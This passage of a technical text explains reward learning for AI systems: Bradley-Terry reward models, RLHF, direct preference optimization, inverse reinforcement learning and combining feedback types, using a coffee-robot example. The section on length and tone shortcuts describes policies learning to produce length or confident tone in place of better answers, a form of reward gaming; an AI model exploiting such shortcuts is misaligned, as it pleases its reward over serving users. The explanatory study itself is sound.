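Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the penalty equals λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Too much optimization eventually makes the summaries worse, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten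 times larger without feedback training.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general instructions, using 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. To get more comparisons each time a labeler read a prompt, they asked for a ranking of four to nine responses, which gives six to 36 pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one data set, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the network trained on the same text eight times and began to memorise it. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from a ranking into the same batch and averaging their losses. The network then processes each response once and is updated once for the whole ranking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains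 that without averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. A ranking of nine, with 36 pairs, would count six times as much as a ranking of four, with 6 pairs.

To validate the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted 69.6% of the new labelers' choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose answers it had trained on. It could not reach 100% because two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single labeler about 84% of the time if labelers disagreed equally often on every pair of responses, but only 73% of the time if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

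### Direct preference optimization

The recipe so far needs two networks and a reinforcement-learning stage to connect them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same comparisons can train the policy directly. They began with the policy that best balances the score against the KL penalty, which has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\lambda}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

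This is a Boltzmann distribution weighted by how likely each response was to begin with. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. With the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for one pair is

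$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\lambda \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This loss is the reward-model loss with a different expression for the gap. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every gap is 0 and every loss is 0.69. Suppose λ is 0.1 and each response has 200 tokens (pieces of text the model produces one at a time). To reach a gap of 2, the policy has to make each token in the preferred response about 5% more likely and each token in the other response about 5% less likely.

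The formula does not limit which preferences the method can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function has an equivalent in this form that differs only by an amount that depends on the prompt. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimization controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and short dialogues.

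Direct preference optimization is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning on a learned reward, but it learns from a fixed set of pairs and never scores new responses as the policy changes. The Pong agents trained only on early comparisons went wrong for a similar reason. The coefficient λ, which is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, does not always do so. When each pair is judged only once, its judgments are necessarily unanimous, and the loss keeps falling as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero.

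### Sample size and coverage

With a linear reward there is a simple estimate of how many comparisons are enough. Let $d$ be the number of features, $n$ the number of comparisons, and γ the smallest value of $p(1 - p)$ among the pairs. Let Σ be the average of $z z^\top$, where $z$ is the difference between the features of the two items in a pair. For large samples, the Fisher information gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{w} - w)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat{w} - w)\right] \lesssim \frac{d}{\gamma n}$$

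The left-hand side is the average squared error of the predicted gaps, so ten times as many comparisons reduce the typical error by a factor of about three. In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a finite-sample bound with the same dependence on $d$ and $n$.

However, this is an average over pairs like those in the data. Suppose the coffee robot's owner compares route A with route D 190 times and prefers A 139 times, but compares B with D only ten times and prefers B eight times. Relative to D, the estimated score is 1.00 for A, with a standard error of 0.16, and 1.39 for B, with a standard error of 0.79. B's score is much less certain because the data include so few comparisons with B. A robot that chooses the route with the highest estimated score will choose B, even if the owner's true weights are "balanced" and A and B are equally good.

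A pessimistic robot subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimated reward before it chooses. With a margin of one standard error, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.60, so it chooses A. The margin matters more for a language model, which can choose from a vast number of responses that the data cover poorly. The reward model is likely to overrate the response with the highest estimate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood reward can fail for this reason, and that a pessimistic policy does well if the data cover the behaviour of a good policy, which is a much weaker condition than covering every possible behaviour.

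More recent work suggests that the KL penalty can replace pessimism. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that with the penalty, a policy can use the estimated reward without adjusting it. Coming within ε of the best policy then takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, provided the data cover that policy. Without the penalty, the number is usually proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many. The penalty helps because, for rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy never makes a response more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, so it can't put all its probability on one overrated response.

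But that limit is loose when the penalty is weak. At λ = 0.1 it is about 22,000. The same factor multiplies Wu and colleagues' bound for a general preference model that learns as it goes. The result is probably more useful for explaining why ordinary training works without explicit pessimism than for predicting how many comparisons a project will need.

Sun and colleagues prove an error bound for neural networks that also falls to zero as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the network's numerical summary of a response, and $s$ reflects the smoothness of the true reward and the regularity of the preferences. With $s = 2$ and $d = 1{,}000$, halving the bound would take $2^{501}$ times as many comparisons. Real reward models learn much faster than that, presumably because preferences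 depend on far fewer than 1,000 independent qualities.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues also question whether a reward model needs the Bradley-Terry formula. If a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores that put the responses in the right order will lead to the same choice. They call the goal of ordering responses correctly "order consistency" and show that an ordinary classifier can be trained for it too. The classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and its output serves as the score.

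The three written answers from the earlier example, with strengths 6, 2 and 1, show why this can work. If each answer faces the other two equally often, A wins 80% of its comparisons, B 46% and C 24%. Converting these rates to log-odds gives gaps of 1.58 between A and B and 1.00 between B and C. The true gaps are 1.10 and 0.69, so the classifier overestimates the gaps but ranks the answers correctly.

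A classifier can rank answers in the wrong order if some are compared with stronger answers than others are, just as win totals can misrank chess players when some face stronger opponents. It will tend to underrate a good answer that is compared only with excellent ones.

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models, two data sets and six levels of label noise. They conclude that classifiers are an effective alternative, and that the approach is more flexible because it works with any off-the-shelf classifier.

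The argument is convincing for choosing the best of several responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the reward gaps. Under a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$, a reward gap of $\Delta$ between two responses multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the better one over the other by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$ in the optimal policy. If every gap grows by the same proportion, a larger $\lambda$ will compensate. If some gaps grow more than others, the policy will overemphasize the wrong improvements, even though the reward model ranks the responses correctly.

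Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, and argue for comparisons across prompts. These would show whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher score than a good answer to another, which same-prompt comparisons do not show. Cross-prompt comparisons would not work with direct preference optimization, because $Z(x)$ would no longer cancel.

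### Length, tone and other shortcuts

A comparison records which response a person preferred but not why. Suppose the coffee robot's owner only compares route C with route D. C is both faster and further from the laptop, and it scores 1.2 under all three sets of weights. No number of such comparisons would show whether the owner cares about speed or clearance. The training step described earlier gave equal credit to both.

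Length can become a shortcut in the same way. Longer summaries tend to contain more of the important points, so people often prefer them, and a network can reduce its loss by rewarding length itself. A confident or friendly tone can also become a shortcut if it tends to accompany good answers in the training data. The policy then learns to produce these features, which is usually easier than improving the answer.

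Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries that people had improved with small edits. The larger model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. Length also accounted for some of the success of their best summarization policy. After the researchers corrected for length, people preferred its summaries to human-written ones around 65% of the time, about five percentage points less than before.

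One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), using simulated robot arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube had a fixed colour in each task, such as red for picking up and blue for placing. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model for the picking task was right on 98% of new pairs with the same colours, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours.

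In their method, each comparison comes with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable network turns the trajectory into a vector $\phi$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\, \psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

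The Bradley-Terry loss applies only to the reward from the first part. A second loss penalises any difference between the two trajectories' rewards from the remainder, so colour is unlikely to be used to explain the choice. A third loss prevents the first part from accounting for the whole reward.

Training on two tasks together with reasons gave 82% accuracy on picking with swapped colours, compared with 60% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on both tasks without reasons. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons included a reason. The gain was larger when the robot worked from camera images, with accuracy on the same task rising from 17% to 71%. With four tasks, however, accuracy on pulling the cube fell from 91% to 86%.

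The problem in the experiment was unusually simple because a program generated all the labels and reasons, and a single reason explained every choice between the cubes. A person comparing two essays may have several reasons for their choice and may not know that length was one of them. The method should help most where people can say what they care about, but Hwang and colleagues tested it only on simulated robots.

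### Scores and written judgements

The Bradley-Terry loss is still the usual starting point for models that output a single score, and researchers continue to adapt it. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a margin from the score difference inside the logistic function, so the network has to score some pairs further apart than others. The margin is larger when the network, used as a language model, also assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. The paper reports a 13% improvement over the standard loss in ranking role-play dialogues.

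The main alternative in 2026 is a generative reward model, a language model that writes a critique of two responses and then names the better one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes these models as more accurate and robust than models that output only a score. Developers usually train generative reward models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for naming the response that people preferred.

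This training has a weakness, because a model that guesses will be right half the time. Wang and colleagues compared the critiques with human-written ones for the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 34%, and a smaller model built specifically for judging with 44%. On mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model judged whether the critiques matched, and a sound critique can differ from the human one. The researchers checked this matching on only 49 examples, and it got 45 right.

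Wang and colleagues then gave the model an extra reward when its critique made the same main points as the human one, and its verdicts also became more accurate. A written judgement still takes much more computation than a score, because the model has to generate a passage of text for each pair, while a scalar model needs only one forward pass per response. The two approaches can also be combined. Because human critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model to score the critiques that had no human version to compare against.

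## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function that would explain the behaviour in a set of demonstrations. It is called inverse because reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well.

A simpler way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state and needs no reward function. However, small mistakes can build up, because a slightly wrong action takes the robot into a state that the demonstrator never visited, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. A copied policy also depends on the original surroundings. If the coffee robot has only copied route C, it will repeat the same motion after its owner moves the laptop, whereas a robot that has learned how much speed and clearance matter can plan a new route.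 For this reason, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function usually transfers to new situations better than a policy does.

In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a policy trained on a learned reward did 64% better than pure imitation on one simulated surgical task and 45% better on a second. This may be partly because the policy practises during training and experiences the consequences of its own errors. But the reward was learned by ranking deliberately imperfect demonstrations, and imitation does not use rankings, so they may also account for some of the gain.

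### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The basic difficulty is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, as Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A constant reward, for example, makes any demonstration optimal, because all trajectories of the same length earn the same total.

In the coffee example, route C is the best route if its return is at least as high as that of A and B:

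$$0.6\,(w_{\text{speed}} + w_{\text{clearance}}) \ge w_{\text{speed}} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6\,(w_{\text{speed}} + w_{\text{clearance}}) \ge w_{\text{clearance}}$$

With non-negative weights, this holds whenever neither weight is more than 1.5 times the other. The weights (1, 1), (10, 10) and (5, 4) all fit a demonstration of C. The weights (0, 0) also fit, because all four routes then tie.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which a linear program can find efficiently. If no weight may exceed 1, this rule picks (1, 1), under which C scores 0.2 higher than A and B. But an owner with weights (1, 0.8) would also have demonstrated C, so choosing (1, 1) over those weights is a convention.

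A method that requires the demonstration to be optimal also fails after a single mistake. If the owner takes route D once, the only non-negative weights consistent with the demonstrations are (0, 0).

### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every trajectory a probability instead. They kept the assumption of Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no trajectory beyond what the features require:

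$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f_\xi}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{w \cdot f_{\xi'}}$$

Here $f_\xi$ is the vector of feature totals along trajectory $\xi$. The equation is the Boltzmann formula for a demonstration, with β absorbed into the weights and $Z(w)$ as the normaliser.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner demonstrates route C, β = 1, and the three candidates from before are equally likely. The table gives $e^R$ for each route, the sum of these values, and the resulting probabilities.

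| Candidate | A | B | C | D | Normaliser | Likelihood of C | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7.39 | 1.00 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 12.71 | 0.261 | 0.303 |
| Balanced | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 9.76 | 0.340 | 0.394 |
| Caution | 1.00 | 7.39 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 12.71 | 0.261 | 0.303 |

Route C has the same return, 1.2, under all three candidates, so that return alone cannot be used to distinguish them. All the evidence comes from the normaliser, which varies between candidates because the returns of the routes the owner did not take vary. An owner who wanted only speed would have had a strong reason to take A, and one who wanted only caution would have had a strong reason to take B. If C and D had been the only routes, the likelihood would have been 0.77 under every candidate, and the demonstration would have given no evidence for one over another.

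The evidence is weak here because an owner with β = 1 is erratic. Ten demonstrations of C in a row would raise the probability of "balanced" to 88%. With β = 10, one demonstration of C would raise it to 99.9%.

### Matching the demonstrated features

Without a short list of candidates, one can search for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If $\tilde f$ is the average of the demonstrated features, the average log-likelihood per demonstration is

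$$\ell(w) = w \cdot \tilde f - \ln Z(w)$$

The derivative of $\ln Z(w)$ is the sum of $f_\xi\, e^{w \cdot f_\xi}$ over all trajectories, divided by $Z(w)$. That is the average of the features under the model, so the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell(w) = \tilde f - \sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid w)\, f_\xi$$

or demonstrated features minus expected features. The Bradley-Terry gradient has the same form, with actual wins minus expected wins.

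Suppose the owner demonstrates many routes and their average features are (0.48, 0.48). At weights of (0, 0), each route has a probability of 25% under the model, and the expected features are (0.4, 0.4). The gradient is (0.08, 0.08), so both weights should rise. At (1, 1), the expected features are also (0.48, 0.48) and the gradient is zero. With a single demonstration of C, no finite weights make the gradient zero, because raising both weights together always makes C more probable. As with unanimous comparisons, a prior or a penalty is needed to keep the weights finite.

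Because the return is a weighted sum of the features, a policy with the same average features as the demonstrator has the same average return, whatever the true weights are. But such a policy also repeats the demonstrator's mistakes. In this example, it takes route D 10% of the time and averages a return of 0.97 under the "balanced" weights. A robot that uses the learned weights to pick the best route always takes C and gets a return of 1.2.

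### Adding up the trajectories

The coffee robot has four routes, but a task with 50 steps and four possible actions at each step has about 10³⁰ trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end. Let $Z_t(s)$ be the sum of $e^{\text{return}}$ over all the ways to continue from state $s$ at step $t$. If action $a$ leads to state $s'$, then

$$Z_t(s) = \sum_a e^{r(s,a)}\, Z_{t+1}(s')$$

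Each action's probability is its term divided by the sum. A forward pass from the starting state then uses these probabilities to compute how often the model visits each state, which gives the expected features. With 100 states, the backward pass adds up 50 × 100 × 4 = 20,000 terms.

The result differs from that of a model in which people choose one action at a time, based on the best return each action makes possible. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths to a destination, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-level model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so it gives one half to the separate path and one quarter to each of the others. They object that under such a model the best route may not be the most probable one. This complicates inference, but it does not show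 that drivers compare whole routes.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on GPS recordings of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and tested the predictions on 7,403 trips. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.7% for the action-level model's learned costs and 72.4% for the fastest route. Learning a reward improved the prediction by five or six percentage points, while the choice between the two likelihoods changed it by only about one. The models differed more clearly in the probabilities they assigned. On average (a geometric mean), the maximum-entropy model made the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as probable as the action-level model did. To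 save time, the researchers summed only over reasonably good routes, which assumes that the drivers considered only those routes.

### Random outcomes

The backward calculation assumes that each action has only one possible result. For actions with random results, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's weight by the probability of its outcomes. They described this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

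*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows how the model can go wrong. A traveller can take a long, safe path to a goal or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to disaster the other half. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and disaster gives −100. If we ignore discounting, the safe path has a weight of $e^1 = 2.72$, the lucky shortcut has half that, and the unlucky shortcut has almost none. The model therefore predicts that the traveller will take the shortcut a third of the time and almost always be lucky, which no policy could achieve.

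This also distorts the inferred reward. The predicted share of shortcuts never falls below a third, however severe the disaster. In this model, the danger of the shortcut therefore can't account for a traveller who always takes the safe path, so the fit has to change some other reward.

The causal version averages over the random outcomes before it compares the actions:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

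The shortcut now has a value of −49.5, compared with 1 for the safe path, and its probability is about 10⁻²². The method maximizes the entropy of the person's choices, given what they know when they make each one. The entropy of whole trajectories would also include randomness in the results of those choices. When each action has only one possible result, maximizing either entropy is equivalent.

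### Keeping the uncertainty

The maximum-entropy method usually returns one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir compute a posterior over reward functions instead, as in the coffee table but with a continuous range of candidates. Their likelihood is the action-level one, with α in the role of β:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}}$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The prior can express knowledge about the task, for example that most states have almost no reward. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to picking the single most probable reward under one such prior.

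The program samples from the posterior. It starts with a random reward function, proposes a small change, and works out whether the optimal policy changes too. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior probability, and accepts any other change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. The accepted rewards form a sample from the posterior. Because the program uses only ratios, it never has to add up the posterior over all rewards.

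The likelihood's normaliser depends on the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir's posterior formula treats it as a constant. In the coffee example, doing so would leave every candidate at one third, because only the normaliser distinguishes them.

They prove that a robot that must commit to one policy should optimize the average reward over the posterior. The demonstration of C changes only how sure the robot should be. The average weights are still (1, 1), so the robot would take C with or without the demonstration.

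The main drawback of Bayesian methods is the amount of computation they need. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, in their basic form, they have to solve a planning problem for every proposed reward, perhaps thousands of times. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, where it recovered the reward and the policy from imperfect agents better than Ng and Russell's method did.

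### When nobody can list the trajectories

A robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions, so even the backward calculation is out of reach. One alternative is to estimate the normaliser from $N$ sampled trajectories, dividing each term by the probability $q(\xi_i)$ of drawing that trajectory:

$$Z(w) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{R_w(\xi_i)}}{q(\xi_i)}$$

The estimate is poor if the sample misses the trajectories with the highest returns. Suppose we draw two of the four coffee routes at random and get B and D. Without A, the estimated normaliser under "speed" is 4 instead of 12.71. The likelihood of C then appears to be 0.83 instead of 0.26, so we would wrongly count C as evidence for "speed" when it is evidence against it.

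Guided cost learning reduces this problem by training the sampler along with the reward. As Gleave and Toyer describe it, a few steps of reinforcement learning after each change to the reward move the sampler towards trajectories that score well under the new reward. The sampler also draws some trajectories that resemble the demonstrations. The sampler does not have to be optimal, because dividing by $q$ corrects for the difference.

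*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) approximates the reward near the demonstration. If the return is roughly quadratic there, the sum over trajectories becomes an integral with an exact formula. The demonstration then only has to be better than small variations of itself, but the method gets no evidence from very different alternatives, such as going round the other side of the laptop.

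Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from the policy's, while the policy learns to produce actions that the classifier cannot distinguish. The classifier has a special form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

$D$ is the probability that the action came from the demonstrator, $\pi$ is the current policy and $f$ is a learned score. Training never computes a normaliser over trajectories. When the policy matches the demonstrator, $D$ is one half everywhere and $f$ equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. $f$ therefore measures how good an action is compared with the others in that state, and recovering a reward from it requires further assumptions. Gleave and Toyer note that many of the key results hold only when transitions are deterministic.

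Gleave and Toyer also warn that tests of these methods can be misleading. In many simulated tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so any positive reward per step, even a constant one, teaches the robot to stay upright. Some network designs can produce only positive rewards. A method can therefore appear to solve the task without learning anything from the demonstrations. To prevent this, they recommend fixed-length episodes.

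### Unskilled and biased demonstrators

A low β allows for random mistakes, but the value of β has to be roughly right. Suppose the owner has "balanced" weights and demonstrates A by mistake. With β = 1, the probability of "speed" rises from one third to 62%. With β = 10, it rises to 90%, because a β that high implies that the owner rarely makes mistakes.

The result also depends on the choice set, which Jeon and colleagues point out is not observed in a demonstration. If the owner in this example had never thought of route C, the correct figure at β = 10 would be 67%, not 90%. The model would be counting the failure to take C as evidence, although the owner never rejected it.

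Systematic errors are harder to correct because the fit reproduces the features the demonstrator tends to show. An owner whose hand always drifts towards the laptop will teach the robot that clearance is unimportant, much as the students in the driving simulator would have taught a car to drive too aggressively. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator's policy is constant and involves no exploration, so someone still learning the task violates both assumptions.

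Even a perfect demonstrator cannot teach the weight of a feature that never varies. If there is no laptop on the desk during training, clearance from a laptop is the same for every route. Clearance then contributes the same factor to every term in the likelihood, and that factor cancels.

Two features that always change together cause a similar problem. Suppose the owner can choose only between A and B, where more speed always means less clearance. If the owner chooses each equally often, the weights (1, 1) fit, but so do (−1, −1), which would make D the best of the four routes. Gleave and Toyer observe that rewards that match on the demonstrations can still differ on states that never occurred in them. Asking people for comparisons that include those states can resolve this.

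### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop both the assumption of an optimal demonstrator and the Boltzmann model of mistakes. They need only an upper limit, $\varepsilon_k$, on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible return. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, the rewards that remain possible are

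$$\mathcal{R} = \left\{ r : \max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \text{ for every } k \right\}$$

The overall scale of the rewards is fixed, because otherwise a limit on the shortfall would have no clear meaning. Each new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

Suppose one member of the coffee robot's household demonstrates route A, another demonstrates route B, and each route's return is known to be within 0.25 of the best. Under "speed", B's return is 2 below the best, which rules out "speed". A rules out "caution" in the same way. Under "balanced", A and B are both only 0.2 below C, the best route, so "balanced" is the only candidate left. The robot should therefore take route C, which nobody demonstrated. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 would also favour "balanced", but would give it a probability of only 46%.

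Kim and colleagues prove that the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set if either of two conditions holds. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are tight. The second is that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one of them has a nearly exact limit and behaves in a way that rules that reward out. This second condition can hold even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. Both results assume that the limits are valid, so that they never exclude a correct reward.

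The researchers tested the coverage result on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy baseline, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. For each portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators acted as if it were not there, so a method that fits the pooled behaviour learns to ignore it.

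A similar pattern appeared with a small language model that had to call arithmetic tools, using five demonstrators who each knew one tool. The learned score was higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the baseline. These demonstrators suit the method unusually well because their skills complement each other without overlapping, whereas human demonstrators often share blind spots.

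The set still contains the constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues pick the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be much worse, such as random action. This resembles Ng and Russell's rule and needs similar outside knowledge.

The limits may be unknown in practice, so Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. The choice matters a lot in the coffee example, where a limit of 0.1 would rule out all three candidates and a limit of 2 would rule out none.

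## Putting demonstrations and comparisons into one likelihood

After one demonstration of route C, the probabilities of "speed", "balanced" and "caution" are 0.303, 0.394 and 0.303. Suppose the coffee robot's owner also answers a few comparisons. The route and the answers depend on the same weights, so one calculation can use both if we can model how the owner produces each kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues do this by treating every kind of feedback as a choice.

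### Feedback as a choice

They call their model reward-rational choice. To apply it, one first writes down the choice set, which contains everything the person could have done instead. One then needs a mapping from each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or the press of a button. This mapping is the grounding function, ψ. An option may stand for a single trajectory or for a probability distribution over several. Finally, the person makes a Boltzmann-rational choice based on the expected return of each option:

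$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

In comparisons and demonstrations, each option is already a trajectory and stands for itself. Other kinds of feedback take more thought.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
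| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | Itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Stopping at that point, or carrying on |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned motion, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might give | All the trajectories that fit it, each equally likely |

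Suppose the owner switches the robot off as it sets out on route A. The owner could have let it continue, so switching it off is a choice of standing still over route A. If we treat standing still as slow but well clear of the laptop, with features (0, 1), then switching the robot off provides the same evidence as preferring B to A.

For an instruction, the formula uses the average return of the trajectories that the instruction allows. Suppose the owner will say either "stay clear of the laptop", which allows B and C, or "be quick", which allows A and C. Under the "caution" weights, the average return is 1.6 for the first instruction and 0.6 for the second, so an owner with β = 1 gives the first one 73% of the time. The same owner would choose B over A 88% of the time. The instruction is weaker evidence than the direct comparison because C fits both instructions.

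*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings. Ratings fit less well because the choice set is a range of numbers, and the grounding function maps every number to the trajectory the person is rating. All the options then have the same return, so the Boltzmann formula makes every rating equally likely. Learning from a rating requires a further rule that links returns to ratings.

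### Multiplying the likelihoods

As before, the likelihoods multiply if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. For $n$ pieces with one trajectory per option, the product is

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\left(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp\left(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\right)}$$

Each piece of feedback has its own choice set, grounding function and rationality coefficient. Suppose the coffee robot's owner demonstrates C, then says that B is better than A, and then says that C is better than B. With β = 1 for all three pieces, the probabilities change as follows.

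| Feedback | Likelihood under "speed", "balanced", "caution" | Posterior for "speed", "balanced", "caution" |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates C | 0.261, 0.340, 0.261 | 0.303, 0.394, 0.303 |
| Prefers B to A | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0.072, 0.394, 0.533 |
| Prefers C to B | 0.769, 0.550, 0.310 | 0.127, 0.495, 0.378 |

The preference for B over A greatly lowers the probability of "speed", because an owner with those weights would give up 2 units of return by choosing B. The probability of "balanced" doesn't change, because the answer had a probability of one half both under those weights and overall. The preference for C over B lowers the probability of "caution", under which choosing C would lose 0.8 units of return. It also restores some of the probability of "speed", under which C is clearly better than B.

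The second answer made the robot less certain because it went against the leading candidate. The robot's uncertainty about the weights fell from 1.58 bits to 1.57 after the demonstration and to 1.29 after the first answer, then rose to 1.41 after the second.

The demonstration still matters, although it removed little uncertainty. Without it, the two answers would leave "balanced" and "caution" almost level, at 0.430 and 0.427. The demonstration multiplies the odds of "balanced" over "caution" by 1.3, which accounts for nearly all of the final lead. The order of the three pieces of evidence doesn't affect the result, because their likelihoods are multiplied.

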